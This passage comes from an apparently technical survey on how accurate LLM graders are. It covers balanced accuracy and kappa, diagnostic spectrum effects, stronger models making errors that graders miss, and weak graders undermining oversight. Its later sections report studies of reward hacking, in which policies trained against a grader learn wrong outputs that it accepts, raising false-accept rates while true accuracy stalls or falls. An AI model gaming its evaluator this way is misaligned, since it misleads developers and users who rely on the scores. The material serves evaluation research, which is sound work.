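They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. When violations were very rare, choosing by plain accuracy damaged the rankings more than twice as much as when the classes were balanced, while choosing by balanced accuracy damaged them only slightly more. But the simulation drew each judge's error rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so the judges usually differed far more than serious candidates would.

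Using balanced accuracy doesn't make up for the shortage of wrong outputs. With 200 labels and a policy that is 95% accurate, half of the score depends on about 10 outputs, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by 5 points. For the later policy in the example, balanced accuracy has a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 3 for agreement.

Cohen's kappa instead corrects agreement for chance:

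kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the grader would get by accepting the same share of outputs at random. For the later policy it is 92.4%, so agreement of 94.1% gives a kappa of only 0.22, down from 0.71 for the earlier policy, a decline that the agreement rate alone doesn't show.

But kappa can also fall when the grader hasn't changed. Suppose the true-accept rate stays at 98% and the false-accept rate at 30%. Kappa is 0.71 when the policy is 60% accurate, 0.66 at 95% and 0.37 at 99%. Chrome for Developers treats 0.61 as the threshold for substantial agreement between experts. A developer who applied that threshold to this grader would pass it at 95% and fail it at 99%, even though its error rates were the same. A falling kappa can therefore mean that the grader is getting worse, that the policy is getting better, or both.

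Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox of high agreement and low kappa in 1990, and later suggested reporting agreement separately for each class. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several alternatives and recommended the B-statistic, partly because it stays closer to raw agreement when one class dominates. That property makes it a poor choice for checking graders, since in the example above B rises from 0.78 to 0.94 as the grader stops catching errors.

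A high kappa isn't enough to make raw judge scores safe to compare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that tests on uncorrected scores could still show differences that didn't exist. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa made these false findings less common but didn't eliminate them.

### Do rare errors matter?

When only 1% of outputs are wrong, what the grader does with them has little effect on the average score. A grader that accepts all of them overstates the score by at most 1 point, while one that rejects 2% of the correct outputs can understate it by almost 2. In the example with two policies, the reported score was 10.8 points too high for the earlier policy and only 2.1 points too high for the later one, even though the grader had become much worse at catching errors.

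Jain and colleagues' data also support the objection. They tried a rule that marked feedback invalid if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. The rule still missed 69% of the invalid feedback, but after some data cleaning, its estimates of each model's rate of valid feedback were all within 2.8 percentage points of the experts' figures.

A low J magnifies errors in the corrected average, because the correction divides by J. With a J of 0.18, an error of 1 point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of more than 5 points in the corrected accuracy, even if J is known exactly, which it usually isn't. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers had a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the data were consistent with a grader that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Fiedler advises checking J and its interval before trusting a corrected score, and being more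 cautious about every estimate when J is low. Expert labels can reduce the uncertainty, but Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader no more accurate than the policy can at best halve the number of expert labels required.

The objection fails when individual errors do serious harm. Suppose a service answers a million medical questions a day, gets 1% of them wrong and uses a grader to block bad answers. If the grader's false-accept rate is 80% rather than 30%, 8,000 wrong answers reach patients every day instead of 3,000. The overall share of answers that the grader accepts differs by only half a percentage point between the two cases.

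It also fails in training. In a common method, the policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer is rewarded according to how its grade compares with the group's average. If every answer gets the same grade, the policy learns nothing from that group. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that subtracting the average removes the reward that right and wrong answers share, leaving a signal proportional to J if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. In the example, J fell from 0.68 to 0.18, so the training signal would be about a quarter as strong.

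The signal also contains more mistakes. Out of 1,000 outputs from the earlier policy, the grader rejects 280 wrong ones and 12 correct ones. Out of 1,000 from the later policy, it rejects 10 wrong ones and 19 correct ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections penalize correct outputs.

How much harm this does is less clear. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noisy rewards mostly just slow training if J is above zero, but if J is zero or below, training stalls or makes the policy worse. By that account, even a grader with a J of 0.18 would help. For a given J, though, the paper found that a high false-accept rate often did more damage than a high false-reject rate.

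Real graders tend to make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, and J doesn't capture that. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested graders with deliberate error patterns on a fairly simple task. Depending on the pattern, the policy learned late, stopped improving or collapsed, and neither J nor the overall error rate predicted well which would happen.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied software tests that accepted too many programs, and its results were more reassuring. In three families of models, training didn't increase the share of false accepts. The average results also stayed within the margin the researchers had set in advance. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable subset of tasks.

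## Stronger models make errors that graders miss

In the examples so far, we mostly assumed that a better policy's remaining errors are harder to detect, so a grader accepts a larger share of them. Researchers have measured this effect in language models. Medical researchers have known about a similar problem with diagnostic tests since the 1970s.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein reported that a diagnostic test can have different error rates in different groups of patients. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* recounts that the rates varied with factors such as the severity and location of the disease. Researchers now call this variation the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias.

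*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) compared how well a dipstick test detected urinary tract infections in different groups of patients, among 366 adults at a city emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before any testing, doctors estimated each patient's chance of infection from their symptoms. Technicians who didn't know the estimates then ran the dipstick test and a lab culture, which showed who was infected. The dipstick caught 92% of infections among the 107 patients whom doctors had thought likely to have one, but only 56% among the other 259. The second figure is very imprecise, but its 95% interval (3% to 79%) doesn't overlap with the first group's (82% to 98%).

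In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why a test's error rates can change with the group being tested. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and a test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the cutoff, so its error rates depend on how many such people are in the group. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, where some are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

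The same article works through a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares infected hospital patients with orthopedic patients, the test catches 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of the other patients. In the general population, those figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection under the first set of rates but only 50% under the second.

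For a grader, a wrong output is like a case of the disease, and the false-accept rate is the share of cases the test misses. A trusted set full of an old model's blatant errors is like a study of patients with obvious symptoms. The earlier correction formula adjusts for how common wrong outputs are, but not for how hard they are to detect. Usher-Smith and colleagues warn doctors that their calculations have the same gap.

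People may be especially likely to overlook this kind of change. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that studies report variation in the share of cases a test catches much less often than variation in its false alarms. But the change doesn't always occur. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which a test's accuracy varied significantly with disease prevalence in only about one in three. Evaluators should therefore measure whether a grader's error rates carry over from one model to another.

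### Fifteen models grade each other's answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions and then grade answers from all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 math problems, 1,196 questions on academic subjects and 901 reasoning questions. Each model answered every question 64 times, and each grader judged eight of those 64 answers, half of them wrong where possible. The researchers checked the graders' verdicts against reference answers that the graders didn't see.

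Stronger models get the easy problems right, so their wrong answers come mostly from hard ones. To keep this from distorting the comparison, Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that every model got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each model, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Because every model's errors came from the same problems, any difference in detection had to come from the answers themselves.

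On math, the grader Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, but 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all three subject areas and for nearly all graders. Graders had much less trouble with correct answers. Most accepted more than 70% of them whichever model wrote them, and close to 100% of those from the strongest models.

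Suppose a developer measures this grader on Llama's answers and then uses it to grade a policy that is 80% accurate and makes errors like Qwen3-32B's. If the true-accept rate is 95% for both models, the grader accepts 92.6% of the new policy's outputs. Correcting that score with the old false-accept rate of 32% gives an estimate of 96%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected score.

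Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and graders tend to be lenient toward models that resemble them. That may explain part of this drop, but not why graders from other developers also caught fewer of the stronger models' errors.

### Why the errors get past the grader

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-72B graded two wrong answers to a problem that asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. One answer, from Llama-3.1-8B, correctly stated that the sum is even if both people pick 2 or both pick odd primes, and odd if only one of them picks 2. It then added up the probabilities of all three cases and stated that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out the right one, 13/18.

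GPT-4o made its mistake earlier in its solution. It overlooked the possibility that both people pick 2, and so calculated 25/36. This time Qwen2.5-72B accepted the answer and repeated the mistake in its explanation. The grader could evidently solve the problem, but GPT-4o's answer had no contradiction like the one in Llama's, which anyone could find just by reading it.

To see whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for surface-level errors, which they defined as contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the model, the fewer of its wrong answers had such errors. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Stronger models' answers probably differ in other ways too, and GPT-4.1-mini, itself a grader, might miss subtle contradictions.

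Harder problems instead made graders reject more correct answers, but didn't consistently change the share of wrong answers they caught. Graders often solve the problem themselves and compare results, and their solutions are more often wrong on hard problems. On one problem, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected a correct answer of 1/3. In the paper's "hard" group of problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections involved a mistake of this kind.

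So a developer probably can't make up for old outputs just by choosing harder prompts. A trusted set has to contain errors from a stronger model to show how a grader handles them.

Graders still caught fewer errors from stronger models when the team used Qwen3-235B, a larger model, and when it used two reasoning models as graders. The result also held with two other grading prompts, including one that told the grader to solve the problem before judging the answer.

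Stronger models make errors that graders miss, which limits how much developers can gain by filtering outputs with a grader. On fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. Filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap to 2.5 points because it removed so many of the smaller model's errors. The strongest models gained much less from filtering.

GPT-4o's advantage as a grader over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also narrowed as the models they graded got stronger. On the reasoning questions, both graders caught less than half of the errors made by the strongest model in the comparison, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more correct answers. A trusted set made from a weak model's outputs can exaggerate the difference between two graders or, as with the JudgeBench pairs, rank them in the wrong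 order.

### Graders trained on older models' answers

Developers also train graders on labeled outputs, which go stale too. Singh and colleagues tested how well graders trained on older models' answers judge newer models' answers. They divided nine models into two groups by how often each solved Olympiad-style math problems on a single attempt. Models in the weak group, which included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, succeeded 17% to 26% of the time. Models in the strong group, which included their direct successors, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, succeeded 42% to 50% of the time.

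As in JudgeBench, each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and a grader had to pick the right one when the answers were shown in both orders. The pairs from the weak and strong models covered the same questions.

Singh and colleagues trained three graders: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B. None of them trained on its own answers. For the two graders made by Mistral, both the old and the new answers came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, so a change of developer can't explain the results.

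They used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the grader learns to imitate correct judgments by GPT-4o. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to prefer GPT-4o's correct judgments to its incorrect ones. The third method combines the two.

Call a grader "old" if it trained on the weak models' answers and "new" if it trained on the strong models' answers. The paper defines:

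FutureProof = old grader's accuracy on strong models' answers − old grader's accuracy on weak models' answers

RefreshAdvantage = new grader's accuracy on strong models' answers − old grader's accuracy on strong models' answers

BackCompatibility = new grader's accuracy on weak models' answers − old grader's accuracy on weak models' answers

The table shows the results on math questions that the graders hadn't seen in training, in percentage points.

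| Grader | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT + DPO | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT + DPO | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
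| Mistral 24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT + DPO | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

Every old grader did worse on the strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. A developer who tested these graders only on the weak models' answers would have overestimated their accuracy on newer models' answers by that much. Training on the strong models' answers instead always helped, by at most 2 points with SFT alone and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with DPO or the combined method.

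The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral 24B trained with DPO and cites it as evidence that larger graders benefit more from new data. According to the raw accuracies in its appendix, Ministral 8B made that gain with the combined method. With DPO alone, Mistral 24B gained 4.4 points, about the same as Ministral 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B gained the most.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the larger of the two Mistral graders tested did benefit more. It gained 2.0 to 4.4 points, depending on the method, while the smaller one gained 1.3 to 3.2. The old graders also lost less on the strong models' answers than they did in math, at 0.1 to 1.8 points.

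On average across the table's nine rows, switching to new training data raised the grader's accuracy by 4.1 points on answers from the newer, stronger models and lowered it by 1.1 points on answers from the older, weaker ones. In three rows, the new grader was more accurate on both.

The raw accuracies also help explain why the old graders did worse on the strong models' answers. Before any training, the same three models were 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on those answers than on the weak models'. That gap is about as large as the average loss after training on old answers, so the strong models' pairs seem to have been harder to judge from the start. After training on the strong models' answers, the graders did better on those than on the weak models' in eight of the nine cases. So these graders could learn to handle at least some of the newer errors from labeled examples.

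Singh and colleagues also took graders that had trained on old answers with DPO and gave them a shorter round of training on new ones. They conclude that this removes most of the advantage of training from scratch on new ones, but their raw accuracies don't support that. On the strong models' answers, graders trained from scratch on new data were still 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points more accurate than the updated ones. The small numbers in the paper's plot (3.3, 0.0 and 0.7) instead match how much the updated graders gained over the old ones.

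The update narrowed the gap between each grader's accuracy on old and new answers, but for the two Mistral graders this was mostly because they got worse on the old ones. A longer update might work better, since this one had about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for starting over.

With one exception, graders were also 2.1 to 10.2 points less accurate on unfamiliar math questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. If a developer tunes a grader on prompts from the trusted set, the grader's measured accuracy may therefore be too high, even when all the outputs are new.

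The losses in this study are much smaller than the 51-point drop in error detection that Zhou and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. A grader that judges answers one at a time can accept nearly all of them, right or wrong. A grader that must choose between two answers may still pick the right one, even if it would have accepted both separately. A stale false-accept rate is therefore likely to be more misleading for pass-or-fail grading than for choosing between answers.

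### Shared mistakes

A grader is probably most likely to accept an error it would have made itself. If different models increasingly make the same errors, a stronger grader may improve grading less than its accuracy suggests.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that adjusts for this:

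CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The formula looks like Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement depends on the two models' accuracy. Chance agreement is how often the models would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of ten-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 0.4% of the time, for a total of 64.4%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.44. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

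Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure: of the questions two models both get wrong, the share on which they give the same wrong answer. This share was higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. The paper notes that better models may simply choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Whatever the reason for the overlap, a grader that finds the same wrong answer plausible may accept it.

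Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity makes graders lenient. Nine models graded free-form answers from 39 models without seeing the reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

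These are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to essays or software.

Overlapping errors also make panels of graders less useful. If three graders each accept 30% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote accepts about 22%. If all three miss the same errors, the vote accepts 30%, the same as a single grader. When each grader misses most errors, voting can do worse than a single grader. With a false-accept rate of 83%, as in the Qwen example, a majority vote of three independent graders would accept 92% of wrong outputs.

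### When the grader improves too

Zhou, Singh and their colleagues mostly tested small and mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Today's strongest graders would presumably catch many of the errors that Qwen2.5-72B missed, but the models they grade now make different errors. Developers need to know whether graders improve as fast as those models.

There is some evidence that better graders can make up for harder answers. Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally also better graders. In Singh and colleagues' math tests, untrained Mistral 24B scored 38.0% on the strong models' answers, while untrained Ministral 8B scored 33.8% on the weak models' answers. A developer who switched from the smaller grader to the larger one when the newer models came out would have seen the grading score rise, even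 though the answers were harder to grade.

But a grader that can solve a problem may still miss errors in a solution it didn't write. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest math problems, yet their balanced accuracy as graders on those problems differed by about 0.1. On hard problems, better solvers were only slightly better graders, if at all. If stronger models share more of their mistakes, upgrading the grader and the policy together may leave the same errors undetected.

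Both studies also used questions with known answers, so wrong outputs were easy to identify. But when a reference answer exists, a developer can usually give it to the grader, and doing so helped every grader that Krumdick and colleagues tested. The problem is likely to be worse for work such as legal memos or research summaries, which may have no single answer to compare against. These experiments provide the least evidence about this kind of work. They also don't cover models trained against the grader that judges them. Such models can learn to make errors that the grader accepts.

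## Training against a grader changes its error rate

When a grader's verdict is the reward, training shifts the policy toward outputs the grader accepts and away from those it rejects, whether or not the verdicts are right. The false-accept rate can therefore rise during training even if the policy gets no better at the task. This effect comes from selection by one particular grader, so it is separate from the harder-to-catch errors that stronger models make as a by-product of general improvement.

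Suppose the grader accepts a share *f* of the policy's wrong outputs before training, and training makes accepted outputs *w* times as common relative to rejected ones. Then

new false-accept rate = f × w / (f × w + 1 − f)

If *f* is 20% and *w* is 10, the new false-accept rate is 2 / 2.8, or 71%. Rerunning the grader on the trusted set would still give 20%. The same formula applies to correct outputs, where a true-accept rate of 90% rises to 99%.

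On a prompt that the policy never gets right, the only outputs that earn a reward are wrong ones that the grader accepts, so training on it can teach the policy to give those answers but not the right one. Training can also lead the policy to outputs that it almost never produced before, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Reward over-optimization

Researchers have long known that pushing a policy toward a higher score on an imperfect measure can eventually make it worse at the real task. They call this reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for human labels by having a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized policies against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large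 model's score rose and then fell. When the small model picked the best of *n* responses, the large model's score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original policy's, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons improved results. Policy size mattered less, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should optimize given the number of labeled comparisons used to train the reward model.

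These curves show average scores, not how often the grader accepts a wrong output, which is the error rate a trusted set is supposed to measure.

### False-accept rates before and after training

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured that rate directly. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The graders were off-the-shelf language models that stayed the same throughout training. They were given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The reward was the grader's calibrated confidence that the answer was correct.

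Before training, Wang sampled eight answers to each of 256 problems from each policy. Wang used these answers to set a confidence threshold for each grader and policy pair, so that the grader accepted 80% of the correct answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers above that fixed threshold, before training and in steps 101–150.

| Grader | 0.5B policy, before | 0.5B policy, steps 101–150 | 1.5B policy, before | 1.5B policy, steps 101–150 |
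|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.9% | 99% | 55.5% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5% | 86% | 35.9% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1% | 47% | 21.8% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 91% | 53.9% | 91% |

The rate more than doubled for the two best graders, the 3B and 7B Qwen models. The 54% figure should be about 50%, because the program that extracted final answers sometimes misread correct ones as wrong.

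With the 3B Qwen grader and the 0.5B policy, the false-accept rate rose from 26.5% to about 63%, halfway to 100%, in only about 26 steps. Each step used 64 answers, so the grader had scored roughly 1,650, fewer than the 2,048 Wang had used to set the threshold.

Across 12 pairings of policy and grader, the policies' average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. For the 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen grader, accuracy fell from 33% to 25% by step 150, while the share of held-out answers that the grader accepted rose from 57% to 91%.

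Results looked better on the training samples, where, under the 7B grader, the 0.5B policy's accuracy rose from 23% to as much as 47%. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the early rise came from the policy giving its most likely answers more consistently, with no detectable gain when it always picked the most likely next word.

To test whether these policies could learn much from any reward, Wang repeated the training with a reward for matching the reference answer. The 1.5B policy's held-out accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the graders' rewards caused its earlier failure to improve. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its failure might have had another cause.

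How well a grader holds up during training may depend on how far it is ahead of the policy, or on the grader itself. Wang's test of these two theories was inconclusive. In a comparison chosen in advance, the 3B Qwen grader had a bigger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B grader had over the 1.5B policy, but its false-accept rate reached the halfway point 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the first theory. Across all 12 pairings, graders that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training tended to have false-accept rates that moved less of the way from their starting value to 100% (a correlation of −0.69, against −0.30 for the size of the lead). But 12 pairings are too few to show that one correlation is really stronger than the other.

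A grader's size alone was a poor predictor of its final false-accept rate. With the 0.5B policy, that rate was 47% for the 7B Qwen grader, 76% for an 8B Llama and 89% for a 7B OLMo.

### A hidden answer check

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (not the Zhou of *Variation in Verification*), studied a model that grades itself. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, to keep accuracy low, and then judged its own answers without a reference. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds, each with only 128 questions, and measured true accuracy with an exact-match check that was not used in judging or training.

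On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the run Zhou describes in most detail, the false-accept rate rose from 65% to 91%.

The usual correction for grader error wouldn't have helped much. Before training, the grader accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. Putting those rates into the formula gives (0.938 − 0.651) / 0.313, or a corrected accuracy of 92%, but the true accuracy is 20%. A larger trusted set of the original policy's outputs would only have measured the outdated rates more precisely. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, likewise notes that a margin of error from a held-out set applies only while later outputs come from the same pool, and that training against the verifier changes the pool.

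Zhou also ran a control that rewarded exact matches instead of the grader's approval. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. This is good evidence that the reward caused the inflation, since the training method and data were the same.

Graders not used in training also accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers afterward. The false-accept rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. It also rose from 44% to 55% for a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the panel's false-accept rate rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a 14B grader outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

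So developers can't count on restoring the old error rates by switching graders after training, though how far the errors transfer varies. Wang found that wrong answers learned under the 1.5B Qwen grader hardly raised a Llama grader's false-accept rate, while those learned under the larger Qwen graders raised it somewhat.

The inflation doesn't always happen, either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and grader, the false-accept rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. A trusted set made from the old outputs couldn't have shown in which runs the rate had risen, because those outputs would have been the same in all five.

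### How large the overstatement can get

Zhou points out that the grader's score can't exceed true accuracy by more than 1 − accuracy, so a grader can overstate the accuracy of a 95% accurate policy by at most 5 points. The measured cases show how close training came to this limit.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on overstatement | Overstatement after training | False-accept rate after training |
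|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, math without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, math without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, math with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

The limit keeps the average score of an accurate policy from being far too high, but it doesn't cap the false-accept rate. In the third row, the score is too high by less than 9 points, even though the grader accepts more than half of the wrong answers.

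The limits in the table also use accuracy before training, so they hold only if accuracy doesn't fall. In Wang's experiment, the 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% during training against the 1.5B grader, which by the end accepted practically every answer. The grader then overstated accuracy by about 91 points, well above the 67-point limit based on starting accuracy.

### Making the grader answer first

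When told to work out the solution itself and to reject answers when uncertain, Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers after training. The rate dropped to 1.2% when Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The grader could see the policy's answer in both cases.

If the grader reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Its false-accept rate therefore can't exceed the share of those problems it gets wrong, which was about 7% for this model. The grader is in effect writing its own reference answers, and their quality doesn't depend on which policy they are used to check.

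In one variant, Zhou had the grader solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer and also used the result as the training reward. The grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The method needs answers a program can match and a grader that can solve the problems. On programming tasks, where the grader picked the best of 16 candidates, having the grader answer first reduced an 8B grader's overstatement from 38 to 23 points but increased a 1.7B grader's from 59 to 64. The method would also work less well if the grader and the policy tended to make the same mistakes.

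### Larger models and harder tasks

Wang and Zhou show that a fixed grader's false-accept rate can rise sharply within one training run while the policy gets no better at the task. Their results are weaker evidence of how much it would rise at a leading lab. Wang's graders answered yes or no without reasoning, and the training did not penalize moving far from the original policy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low, and the inflation was much smaller when the policy could reason. Grade-school math also has answer keys, so developers don't need a language-model grader for it.

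Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used larger models and open-ended questions. They trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions, each with a rubric. Before training, they compared candidate graders with a panel of three frontier models on the policy's responses, and chose two. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

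Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that the whole panel rejected. With the weaker grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The 14B and 32B medical policies followed the same pattern as the 7B policy under the weaker grader.

This share isn't a false-accept rate, and it could rise simply because the policy runs out of real improvements, so mistakes make up more of what the grader newly credits. But training against the weaker grader did hurt the medical policy's score on a separate benchmark, HealthBench, which peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

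Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the number of grading mistakes grew during training, but the mix of mistakes barely changed. If that holds elsewhere, a trusted set of old outputs may already include the kinds of error that cause trouble later, but too few of them to give the right false-accept rate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) probably uses the largest models in these experiments. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math, using the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed grader. The trained model started slightly less accurate than the grader on these problems and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth fell steadily.

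General improvement could explain some of that fall early on, but not after accuracy began to decline. Weakening the grader made the decline come sooner. The correlation stayed stable for much longer when an opponent was added and trained to criticize each solution before the grader graded it.

### Choosing a grader before training

A trusted set can fail to identify the best grader, even if a developer accepts that the measured error rates will drift. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller graders to imitate a large model, gpt-oss-120b, whose scores they treated as correct. On a fixed set of 738 examples, a 14B grader that scored responses without reasoning reached an agreement of 87.8, where 100 is perfect, compared with 85.9 for a 4B grader that reasoned first.

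Policies trained against the 14B grader ended up with poor scores from gpt-oss-120b, while a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the 4B grader got very high ones. Another 4B reasoning grader produced policies that did badly, even though its agreement on the fixed set, 85.1, was less than 1 point from the successful grader's. Among graders that didn't reason, larger ones only delayed the failure.

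Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found that even its apparent success was misleading, because the policy had learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b as well. Checking a training run with a stronger model therefore can't always replace having experts label some of the new outputs.

A more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a fine-tuned grader with the model its developers had fine-tuned it from. Before any policies were trained against them, the fine-tuned grader was 97.9% accurate and the original model was 93.3% accurate. When the same three starting policies were trained against each grader, all three learned to exploit the fine-tuned grader, but only one learned to exploit the original model. Wang's graders were all off-the-shelf models, so accuracy may be a better guide to which grader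 will resist exploitation when none of the candidates has been specially trained to grade.

Researchers still use old outputs to choose graders. *Eat Your Precision* used 40 responses from the original policy, and Mahmoud and colleagues used responses to 2,000 prompts.

### When the rate stays flat, and where to look

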